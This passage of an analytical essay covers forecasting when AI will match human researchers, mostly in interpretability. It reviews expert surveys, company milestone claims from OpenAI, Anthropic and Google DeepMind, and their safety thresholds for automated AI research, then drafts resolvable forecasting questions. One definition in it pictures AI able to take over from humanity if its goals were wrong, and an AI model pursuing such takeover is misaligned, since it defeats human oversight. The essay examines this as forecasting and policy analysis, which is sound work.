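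The month-long projects reduced the gap between the two groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5, and METR concluded that such a result would resolve most of their disagreement about acceleration. But almost all of the change came from the superforecasters. The experts' median rose by only half a percentage point, which is odd if they thought month-long projects were a serious test of whether AI could automate research. With eight experts, the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, so it can stay the same when several people change their answers, or move a lot when only one does.

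METR calls the results suggestive, which is about as strong a claim as 18 participants can support. Their answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The experts were not a representative sample, and only one had a doctorate in computer science. The pilot is therefore better evidence of what people disagree about than of how likely an acceleration is.

A long definition doesn't guarantee a shared meaning. In METR's study, experts generally took a threefold acceleration in AI progress to imply that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while superforecasters were split. When METR asked about extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median probabilities were above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they were asked to suppose that AI progress had become three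 or ten times as fast. Some of the disagreement is about what would happen, since superforecasters pointed to physical barriers and human intervention, but some is probably about what kind of AI the question described.

Past accuracy gives a reason to lean towards the experts. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But forecasters who were right about how fast AI would improve may still be wrong about what parity in research would lead to, and nobody has yet been able to check a forecast of that kind.

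### Which parts of research go first and last

Interviews can show what people mean when they say AI will automate research. Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI in 2024. All of them expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, such as writing and debugging code, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. They also thought monitoring training runs would be relatively easy to automate. They were less sure about detailed planning, making large systems efficient and organising training across many chips.

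They agreed on this order but not on the speed. Two expected that within five years agents would run experiments from a plain-language description, which could automate half or more of their current work. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. Two years later, staff at AI companies were reporting gains of several times that limit, so the first two were closer.

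The order that Owen's interviewees predicted has held up only in part. In OpenAI's figures for October 2026, agents did best at monitoring training runs, as the interviewees would have expected. But agents did better at analysis than at building research infrastructure, although the interviewees had placed analysis near the end. The comparison is rough, because staff may give agents simple analysis and do the hard interpretation themselves. Still, it's a reason not to treat the predicted order as a timetable.

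*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, most of them at AI companies and universities. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first gets very good at coding, then takes over parts of research and eventually runs whole projects. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of these fifteen thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

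The sample was not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk may have had stronger views than those who didn't. Ten of the 25 came through recommendations and professional contacts.

Neither study treated interpretability as a separate field. Much of interpretability consists of forming hypotheses and deciding what results mean, so if the interviewees' order is right, AI would match human researchers there later than in the engineering side of LLM development. In Khan and colleagues' work on small circuits, however, the stronger models had more trouble testing hypotheses than forming them, which gives some reason to doubt that order.

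### Opinions about whether a milestone has arrived

The answer to a question about the present can depend on the definition as much as a forecast does. Field and colleagues told participants that automated AI research meant AI systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". They had adapted this from a stricter definition, under which AI could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading company. By late 2026 AI had clearly met the looser definition, since METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but there was no evidence that it had met the stricter one. In 2025 one participant had already objected to talk of automated research as something that would suddenly start one day, because it looked gradual to him.

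A more precise definition can also be less relevant to the concern behind it. Field and colleagues asked participants about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. A forecasting researcher told them that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it. The same can happen to an interpretability milestone reduced to a benchmark score.

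Surveys are an easy way to find out whether a definition is ambiguous. Before using "AI matches the median interpretability specialist" as a milestone, a researcher could describe several hypothetical results to specialists and ask which ones would count. In one, AI might solve forty assigned problems while every team still employs people. In another, it might complete whole projects, but only on questions that people chose. If specialists split evenly on a case, the definition does not settle whether it counts, and forecasters who use the definition will be predicting different events.

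Asking the same specialists whether AI has already matched them would be much less useful. A reader of the AI Futures Project's April update asked how anyone would know that the automated coder had arrived, since companies might never reach a clear point at which they would prefer to lay off their programmers. A poll of programmers wouldn't settle this, because most of them have never tried working in a company with no human coders, or gone back to one with no AI. Interpretability specialists would be in the same position, so even if 90% of them said that AI had reached parity, someone would still have to give AI and specialists the same projects and compare the results.

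## How declared milestones have been judged

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, and Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Neither company based its conclusion on a trial in which AI and human researchers did the same projects. The wording of both milestones had also changed since people first discussed them, and well-informed outsiders sometimes drew different conclusions from the same facts.

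### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. The Information reported that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected systems that could do AI research at the level of an intern. This claim is slightly stronger, because an assistant contributes to someone else's research, while a system that does research at an intern's level might finish a small project alone.

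Press coverage added the idea of autonomy within days. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, mentioned the intern and the more advanced researcher in one sentence, then explained that this meant AI that could "autonomously handle entire research projects". Harvey may have meant only the later system, but a reader could easily apply the description to both. By March 2026, press accounts were calling the intern itself autonomous.

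In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published its own assessment.

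That is a fair complaint about the procedure, but it doesn't show that OpenAI made its original goal easier. Interns normally work under direction, so the September definition fits Altman's phrase quite well and falls short only of the autonomous intern described in the March accounts.

The definition has other gaps. It sets no success rate, so a system that "can" do such tasks might still fail at most of them. The name refers to interns, yet OpenAI didn't report how interns would do on the same tasks. According to the announcement, people stepped in during more than half of the successes, but that figure covers tasks of four to eight hours and is little guide to tasks that take days.

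After the announcement, FutureSearch gave a 43% probability that it satisfied FutureSearch's own question about the intern. That question requires a system described as "autonomous", but OpenAI used the word "automated", and its definition includes human direction. FutureSearch also lowered its estimate slightly after considering when AI companies were likely to have, and admit to having, experiments that run in a loop without anyone steering them.

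The 43% is therefore largely a forecast of how a resolver would read one word. Suppose a lenient resolver would certainly accept the announcement and a strict one would accept it one time in ten. A 43% forecast then implies a little more than one chance in three that the resolver is lenient. More data on the agents' success rates would hardly change that chance.

### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. About seven months later he told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether AI wrote 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it did on many teams,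 but "not uniformly".

Amodei hadn't said whose code he meant, or what counted as code. The answers available in the autumn of 2025 differed enormously:

| Code that counts | Estimated share written by AI |
|---|---|
| Code in production, across the industry | 20% to 25% |
| All code, across the industry | About 40% |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% |
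| Code merged by certain teams at Anthropic | About 90% |

The industry figures are weak evidence because The Information got them by asking Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, which cited various surveys and graded the prediction "F". The Anthropic figures come from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the most careful attempt to judge whether the prediction came true.

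Redwood considered only Anthropic's code, which it called the charitable interpretation. It counted the kind of code that employees write or might otherwise have written, probably measured by what they merge into shared codebases. It excluded code that models produce during their own training, and probably scripts that nobody keeps. It included code that people would not have bothered to write without AI, such as extra web pages for viewing results, as long as it was the kind of code they might have written.

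On that basis Redwood judged the prediction probably false. It read Amodei's range of three to six months as implying roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, and guessed that it would really take nine to 15 months. Anthropic later reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026, 14 months after the prediction. That could include 90%, so even the official figure doesn't show whether AI had reached the predicted level by then.

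Redwood's ruling is limited because it relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, which readers can't check, and because its author had predicted that Amodei would be wrong. In the post, the author asked Anthropic to publish a precise figure somewhere official, such as a system card, and to explain what the figure included.

Both men also addressed a broader reading of the prediction. Amodei complained in September 2025 that people thought it had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers, though he had predicted only the share of code AI would write. Redwood's author guessed that even when AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. A reader replied that this would require a steep fall in the quality of merged code, and expected at least a fourfold gain. Kwa's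 later estimate for Anthropic, about 2.5 times the research output from eight times the code, falls between the two.

### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic's safety policy has included a threshold for AI research since October 2024. In March 2025 the company split it into two levels. The lower level was AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. This milestone is fairly clear because it specifies a type of researcher to compare against, an employer and a whole job, but it proved hard to test.

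Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assessed Claude Opus 4.6. The model scored close to the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research tasks. Another set used scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. A score below 0.6 on this set would have allowed the company to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, but the model scored 0.613. The tasks' designer had chosen the 0.6 threshold by judgement.

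A high score on such a test removes one reason to think the model is below the threshold, but doesn't establish that the model has reached it. Using a narrow test this way is reasonable, but it leaves a company without evidence just when the answer is becoming uncertain. The system card for Opus 4.6, quoted by lifearchitect (2026) in *The Memo*, acknowledged that most of the automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling the threshold out.

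Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether better tools and supporting software had a more than 50% chance of turning the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. Staff said that the model couldn't manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities.

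METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explained why this result meant less than it seemed to. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as 16 who put it at 1%, although the difference matters a great deal for a safety decision.

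The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. The introduction told staff that the survey was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and the crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five of the 16 nevertheless gave a different answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Nobody contacted the other 11 to check whether they had misunderstood in the opposite direction, and correcting errors on only one side tends to lower the count. From summaries of the conversations, METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no, when the accurate result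 was 15 people below 50% and one unknown.

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, but mostly for reasons other than the published evidence. These included METR's own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a scientific field. So the conclusion was probably right, although the published evidence for it was inadequate.

METR also questioned Anthropic's inference from one field to others. Anthropic is concerned about automated research in several areas, including energy, robotics and weapons, but it tests only AI research, as an "early proxy" for the rest. A lack of parity in AI research implies a lack of parity elsewhere only if AI research reaches parity first. METR thought this likely but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing the fields. A forecaster who used interpretability as the early proxy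 would need the same kind of argument, and interpretability is a less obvious candidate to reach parity first.

### From one researcher to the pace of progress

Anthropic's threshold no longer refers to an entry-level researcher. The changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the company's other accounts of its revisions show how the threshold changed.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
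| March 2025 | It separates automating entry-level research from dramatically accelerating AI progress |
| February 2026 | A rewritten policy refers to automating or dramatically accelerating the work of large, top-tier teams |
| April 2026 | Anthropic explains that doubling the rate of progress doesn't mean doubling researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | It excludes cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown that has other causes |

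The April change corrected a serious ambiguity. The policy had described the threshold as compressing two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. Anthropic realised that people could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, according to its explanation as reproduced on the site AI for Less Suffering. In the February survey, the median employee estimated that Opus 4.6 had doubled productivity. Someone who read the policy that way and trusted the survey would have concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold in February.

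Anthropic's definition is much more demanding, because each year's gains multiply those of the year before. In the policy's example, compute grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined factor of nine. Doubling the rate of progress would then require a factor of 81. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, which put its threshold at roughly a thousandfold increase in one year.

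The July change concerns the baseline. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools kept it at the old pace. AI would have doubled the rate of progress relative to that slower pace, but models would be improving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, since the trend might never speed up. The pace must now be double both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase. Anthropic admits in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

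Applying it has been difficult too. In August Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. A blogger's reading of the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company was less confident in this rating than before because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models. Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR saw the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. The public statement was true, but it would also have been true of a factor of 1.2, and METR thought that the public version understated the acceleration.

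In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner says most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. In November, Ajeya Cotra read her METR colleagues' broader assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and commented, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She had several months of later evidence, so her judgement doesn't necessarily conflict with her colleagues' view of July.

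More access might not have produced agreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is too close to 2, and too uncertain, to settle the question.

Anthropic's own position changed within about two weeks, as Zinner found by comparing versions of the documents the company filed for its planned sale of shares. On 26 October Anthropic said it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A week later, in an amended filing, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed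 from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

The two documents are consistent because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Including expected doublings makes sense because, by the time benchmark scores show that progress has doubled, the research behind them is months old, and a safety measure that depends on those scores may come too late. In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration until after it happened.

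Outsiders can't check an expectation the way they might check a measurement. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. A question asking whether Anthropic would declare the threshold met in 2026 would resolve as yes, but one asking whether any model it had released by 10 November met the threshold would probably resolve as no, based on the company's own account.

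The November determination also gives very little information about whether AI matches human researchers. The policy's other condition is that an AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. According to its system card, Mythos 5.2 didn't seem close to meeting that condition. Anthropic wrote that another 2026 model, Claude Fable 5.1, "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

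In April, Anthropic argued that a dramatic acceleration would probably require AI that could replace many senior researchers or that had extreme specialised abilities. Its November position is some evidence against that argument, because it expects the acceleration even though its released models are still far from replacing its staff. The evidence is limited, since Anthropic has stronger unreleased models and its determination depends on future models.

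### A mid-career assistant for every OpenAI researcher

Besides its goal of an automated intern, OpenAI has safety thresholds for AI research. Its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives two levels for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a high-performing mid-career assistant. OpenAI treats this as a sign that self-improvement is starting to accelerate, and requires security controls. The upper level is fully automated research, for example by a superhuman agent or through a fivefold speed-up between generations of models. At that level, OpenAI must stop development until much stronger safeguards exist.

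In the internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest model to a mid-career engineer with 2024 tools. This comes unusually close to testing the lower level, because the poll and the level both concern help for an OpenAI researcher and use a mid-career colleague as the standard. The model is presumably worth at least as much to these researchers as the colleague would be, which is good evidence that OpenAI is near or past this level.

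The poll isn't conclusive, because the threshold refers to every researcher and the poll had only 28 respondents, one of whom disagreed. Even if OpenAI had chosen them at random, the true share who prefer the model could plausibly be as low as 82%. Researchers whose work AI does badly, such as those who write code for serving models, might make up much of the remainder. Preference is also an imperfect measure of effect. People may prefer a model because it is available at midnight and they can ask it the same question repeatedly, even if a colleague would have stopped them from working on the wrong project for a month.

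This also explains how a company could announce an "intern" in September and have a model that its researchers prefer to a mid-career engineer. The intern is defined by the kind of task it can do, while the poll measured how useful people find the model. A system with an intern's judgement may be extremely useful if it works quickly and in many copies at once.

The poll only compared two kinds of help, so it has no bearing on the upper level. If OpenAI ruled that its model had reached the lower level, the headline "AI passes OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement" would be accurate, but many readers would take it to mean that OpenAI had automated its research.

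### Google DeepMind's two thresholds

Google DeepMind avoids part of this problem by setting separate thresholds for accelerating machine-learning research and for automating it, whereas either is enough to meet Anthropic's threshold. If Google DeepMind announced that a Gemini model had crossed the acceleration threshold, readers would know that this did not settle whether AI could do the work of Google's researchers.

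FutureSearch reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both thresholds as "not reached". As of October 2026, FutureSearch estimated a roughly 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one by the end of 2027. Its reason was that the company was still well short of its alert thresholds, the lower levels at which it would investigate further.

The 31% is the forecast chance that Google DeepMind will report a crossing, which requires a model to cross a threshold and the company to recognise this and publish it before the deadline. If the company were certain to announce any crossing in time, the chance of a crossing would also be 31%. If it had only a 60% chance of doing so, the same forecast would imply a 52% chance of a crossing. Forecasts of company announcements will therefore tend to give later dates than forecasts of the abilities themselves, particularly where the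 company has to make a judgement against its own interest.

The "not reached" label also doesn't show that Google is behind Anthropic. Expected progress can meet Anthropic's threshold, and the baseline is Anthropic's own earlier rate of improvement. A company that had always improved its models quickly would need a faster pace to double its rate than one that had started slowly.

### What a company gains from its own verdict

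All of these companies judge their own milestones, but their incentives depend on whether the milestone is a goal or a safety threshold. OpenAI's research intern was a goal, and reaching a goal on time makes a company look competent, so the company will be tempted to declare success too early. Reaching a safety threshold usually brings burdensome requirements, so a company will be tempted to keep saying for too long that it hasn't reached one. Anthropic's policy calls for ambitious security projects and comprehensive records of its AI development once AI research reaches the threshold, and OpenAI would have to stop development altogether at its upper level.

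The cases mostly fit this pattern. Amodei called his prediction true on evidence that supported it only for some teams, and the design of Anthropic's February survey made it easier to conclude that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold. Neither case shows bad faith. The November determination is the main exception, since Anthropic declared a safety threshold met before any released model had met it. But a company about to sell shares has other reasons to disclose this, because investors could complain later if it had kept quiet, and some may welcome fast progress.

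Forecasters can use these incentives to decide how much weight to give an announcement. When a company says it has reached its own goal, someone else should check the definition and the data before anyone treats the announcement as evidence of parity. A company's statement that its model remains below a safety threshold deserves similar caution if crossing that threshold would burden the company. An admission that the model has crossed such a threshold is stronger evidence, but only of what the threshold describes.

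Each of these thresholds also concerns a particular employer's staff. Anthropic's replacement condition refers to its own research staff, OpenAI's lower level to OpenAI's researchers, and Google DeepMind's automation threshold to teams at Google. The same model could replace the researchers at a company that mostly tunes existing methods but not those at one that mostly invents new ones. A university group, or an interpretability team at a small company, can't tell from any of these verdicts whether AI matches its own members.

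Under Anthropic's policy, the company needs interpretability once it meets the threshold, but its AI does not have to be able to do interpretability work for the threshold to be met. The steps Anthropic plans to take at that point include systematic assessments of whether Claude behaves as intended, in which interpretability is supposed to play a meaningful part. Its November determination therefore increased the interpretability work the company has to do, without showing which people or AI systems can do it.

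## Writing a question that can be resolved

Anyone who wants a verdict on parity that doesn't depend on a company's own judgement has to write the rules before the results come in. It is hard to write a question that describes the change people care about and also has rules a stranger could apply, because people mostly care about broad changes and exact rules mostly concern particular tests. Either is fairly easy to do alone.

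### Precision and relevance

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) defends vague targets in *Broad timelines*. He compares artificial general intelligence to a cloud that hikers see from the foot of a mountain. They can't say at which step they will enter it, but they know enough to rope themselves together for the part with low visibility. The idea of being "inside the cloud" becomes less useful once they are in a light mist and arguing about whether it counts.

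Ord's own threshold is AI that changes civilisation, for example by being able to take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, by making half of all people permanently unemployable, or by doubling the world's rate of technological progress. He chose it because most plans for making AI go well have to produce results before that point. In an August interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he gave 2038 as his median date but couldn't rule out that it would happen within the next nine months.

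A reader of the essay objected that these examples differ considerably and that people could disagree for years about whether AI was able to take over. Ord accepted this, but replied that a checkable substitute only replaces one difficulty with another. Someone who forecasts when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs still has to forecast how that date relates to the deadline for making AI safe. They also have to think hard about the last 1%, which might be jobs that are reserved for people by law and irrelevant to the danger.

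This defence works well for choosing a career, since nobody has to announce that AI has crossed the threshold. It doesn't help two people who have bet on the date, or a government that wants a rule to take effect when AI reaches parity.

A resolvable question has to pass the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who knew every future fact could answer it without asking what it means. "Will AI match interpretability specialists?" fails, because that person would have to ask which specialists, at what work and with whose help. Metaculus recommends replacing such a question with several that pass. For "Will the US decline as a world power?", its suggestions include whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050 and whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency. Both questions pass the test but could still miss a decline,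 because the US could lose most of its allies while keeping its GDP ranking and its currency's status.

Even when a question is clear, forecasters may also lack the data they need. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined the public record for 62 AI systems and found that only seven had both an estimate of their training compute and a 50% time horizon from METR. None of the closed models from 2026 in the sample had a compute estimate. Of 71 quantitative results, 52 came from a single METR programme, so an error in its tasks would affect most of the record. The public record for interpretability is thinner still, so anyone writing a question about it probably has to arrange for the evidence to be collected.

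### Milestones that come too late to judge

By the time AI can do all AI research, a verdict on whether it can may be useless, and in the worst case nobody will be left to give one. That possibility also distorts forecasts. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example "Will the world end in 2024?", where a forecaster who wants a good score should enter the lowest probability the site allows, because nobody will be scored if the world ends. In a milder case, a panel takes six months to judge research projects, and AI companies release two new generations of models in the meantime.

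Forecasters can instead ask about events that would happen sooner. *Improving judgments of existential risk* notes that forecasting tournaments work well for short-run, verifiable events, but that forecasting these events helps only if they are precursors of the outcome people fear. Nobody yet knows whether parity in interpretability is a precursor of parity in all of AI research.

Asking forecasters to predict each other's answers also makes it possible to score them before the outcome is known. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, this identifies good forecasters almost as well as comparing their answers with real outcomes. It is a reasonable way to choose whom to listen to, but a whole crowd can be wrong about an unprecedented event, and the method would then reward the people who best predicted the crowd's mistake.

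### What question writers can use

A shared dictionary saves each writer from defining the same words, and an open dictionary of AI terms for forecasters already exists. Its *Guidelines* adopt software-style version numbers so that editors can improve a definition without changing the meaning of old forecasts. The *Guidelines* describe the latest release, version 0.3.0, as not yet stable.

A frozen task list keeps the test from changing, and a dated baseline records how well AI does on the day the question opens. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* shows the problems that can arise without them. In late 2025, the institute's panel of experts forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median forecast was a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of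 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later scores may not be comparable. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the difference between 14% and 33% is about three correct answers.

Even a careful revision of a benchmark can widen the measured gaps between systems. Costa compared seven systems on two versions of METR's task suite and found that an eightfold difference in time horizon on the old version corresponded to roughly a twelvefold difference on the new one, although the data would fit anything from eightfold to 18-fold. Resolution criteria should therefore name the benchmark version, and someone should keep the old version running.

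An independent panel can judge work that has no score, as long as the rules state how the panel decides. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), artificial general intelligence counts as having arrived when more than half of the institute's panellists agree that it exists. The definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100 and, if that happens, expected the agreement in 2050.

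When a panel resolves a question, people end up forecasting its vote instead of the event itself. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, found that the institute had reported forecasts of what panellists would say in 2030 as if they were forecasts of AI progress. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects the panel to declare it 90% of the time if it happens and 20% of the time if it doesn't. That person should give a 36% chance of the panel declaring rapid progress (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2). The institute corrected its wording but defended the format, because forecasts of a vote can be scored. titotal recommends asking for both the chance of rapid progress and the chance that the panel will declare it, which adds one line to a survey.

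Fallback sources matter when the main source disappears or won't answer. Metaculus' *Question Template* has fields for a primary and a secondary source, a rule for ambiguous cases and a log of changes. Metaculus' checklist for moderators also separates questions about what a source will say, such as "When will the WHO announce that the pandemic has ended?", from questions about what is true. In the checklist, Metaculus also warns moderators against depending on anyone to say particular words, because people under pressure choose vague ones. One example is the dispute over whether OpenAI's research intern was "autonomous" or merely "automated".

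Graded resolution replaces yes or no with a number, such as the share of projects on which AI did better, so the result doesn't depend heavily on the exact cut-off. *Best practices for question writing* notes that the date when machines can do 100% of jobs could be very different from the date for 99.999%, for uninteresting reasons. A law or a bet still needs a cut-off, so a question can include both a number and a cut-off.

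### A question about interpretability

The milestone is an AI that matches the median interpretability specialist on whole projects without human help. None of the four thresholds considered earlier was adequate alone, so this draft question combines an auditing contest with blind review of projects. It opens on March 1, 2027, with the headline "Will an AI system match the median interpretability specialist by December 31, 2029?"

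| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Domain | Research that explains a trained model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Part A is an audit of 30 models with planted behaviours, in which contestants must support each answer with internal evidence from a method on a list fixed at opening. Part B is a three-month project on a question the contestant chooses, using any method. |
| Comparator | Twenty specialists chosen at random from volunteers with a published paper and two years of full-time interpretability work. They may use AI models whose weights were public at opening. |
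| Human involvement | None after the AI receives its instructions, except to repair hardware. |
| Budget | The same deadline and the same compute for experiments on both sides. Running the AI may cost up to five times the specialists' pay. |
| Evidence | Part A: the share of behaviours each side identifies. Part B: 20 AI projects and 20 human ones in random pairs. Three reviewers run the code for each pair and choose the better project without knowing which is which. |
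| Rule for yes | In one round, the AI's success rate in Part A is at most ten percentage points below the specialists', and it wins at least eight of the 20 pairs in Part B. |
| Resolver | Nine interpretability researchers from at least five organisations, with no financial tie to the AI's developer. They name one AI system before each round and publish their votes. |
| Deadline | Two rounds, ending by December 31 in 2028 and 2029. |
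| Missing data | If no round takes place, the question is void. Unpublished results count only if the panel can inspect the projects. If fewer than a quarter of the specialists have used a listed method in the past year, Part A lapses and Part B decides. |

An AI exactly as good as the specialists would win half of the pairs on average. If passing required ten wins, it would fail 41% of the time by chance. Requiring eight lowers this to 13%, but an AI that wins only 30% of such comparisons in the long run would then pass Part B 23% of the time. If five companies each entered an AI of that quality, there would be a 73% chance that at least one passed, so the panel tests only one system per round.

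The specialists' AI tools have to be models with public weights, because a company may withdraw a closed 2027 model before 2029. The panel should also test the best AI of early 2027 in a small pilot, so that forecasters don't spend two years predicting a milestone that AI has already reached.

### LLM development and all of AI research

Progress in LLM development is easier to score. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one researcher suggests a concrete milestone: AI proposes an idea for the next post-training paradigm and verifies that it works at a scale of 30 billion. Meeting this milestone would show that AI had contributed something important, but it wouldn't compare AI with human researchers, and experts could argue at length about what counts as a new paradigm. The draft below keeps the scale, which presumably refers to parameters, and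 adds a comparison with people.

The headline of the question about one field is "Will an AI system match the median team of language model developers by December 31, 2029?" The question about AI research as a whole is "Will an AI system match the median specialist in every major field of AI research by December 31, 2031?"

| Term | LLM development | All AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Devising an improvement to the training of a model with about 30 billion parameters, carrying it out, and serving the finished model to test users | Projects of the contestant's choice in eight fields: interpretability, LLM development, alignment training, safety evaluations, computer vision, robot control, machine-learning theory, and models for scientific data |
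| Comparator | Ten teams of three people, each with two years' experience of training language models | Twenty specialists in each field, chosen as for interpretability |
| Human involvement | None, except to repair hardware | The same, but people may handle robots on the AI's instructions |
| Budget | Eight weeks and equal compute; the AI may cost up to five times the team's pay | Three months and equal compute and equipment; the same limit on cost |
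| Evidence | Scores on tests that stay secret until the end | Blind comparison of 20 pairs of projects in each field |
| Rule for yes | The median of five AI attempts equals or beats the median team | The AI wins at least eight pairs in every field |
| Resolver | An independent evaluator named at opening, with a named substitute | A nine-member panel for each field, under the same rules on conflicts of interest |
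| Deadline | One round, ending by December 31, 2029 | One round, ending by December 31, 2031 |
| Missing data | Void if fewer than eight teams finish; private results count only if the evaluator can repeat the training run | No if the AI fails in any field; void if it fails in none but some fields remain untested |

The LLM question uses the median AI attempt because taking the best of five would reward luck. The question also includes serving, where AI has been weak.

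A yes requires testing all eight fields, which would be very expensive. But the panels can test the fields in random order and stop at the first failure, since one failure is enough for a no. If AI falls short in two of the eight, they will need to test three fields on average to find a failure.

A graded version could cost even less. In *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, forecasters predicted which conclusions a researcher would reach about many historical claims, and she then evaluated only a random sample. Forecasters could likewise predict the result in all eight fields while the panels tested three chosen at random. This would be a reasonable way to estimate the share of fields in which AI has reached parity, but a poor way to check that it has done so in all of them. If AI fell short in one field, the panels would miss it 62.5% of the time.

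To guard against projects that are all of one kind, the panels could require each field's projects to cover all six phases of research in Epoch AI's task list as it stood when the question opened. Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt and asks readers to point out missing tasks, so any tasks missing from that version would stay missing.

### Three ways the interpretability question could turn out

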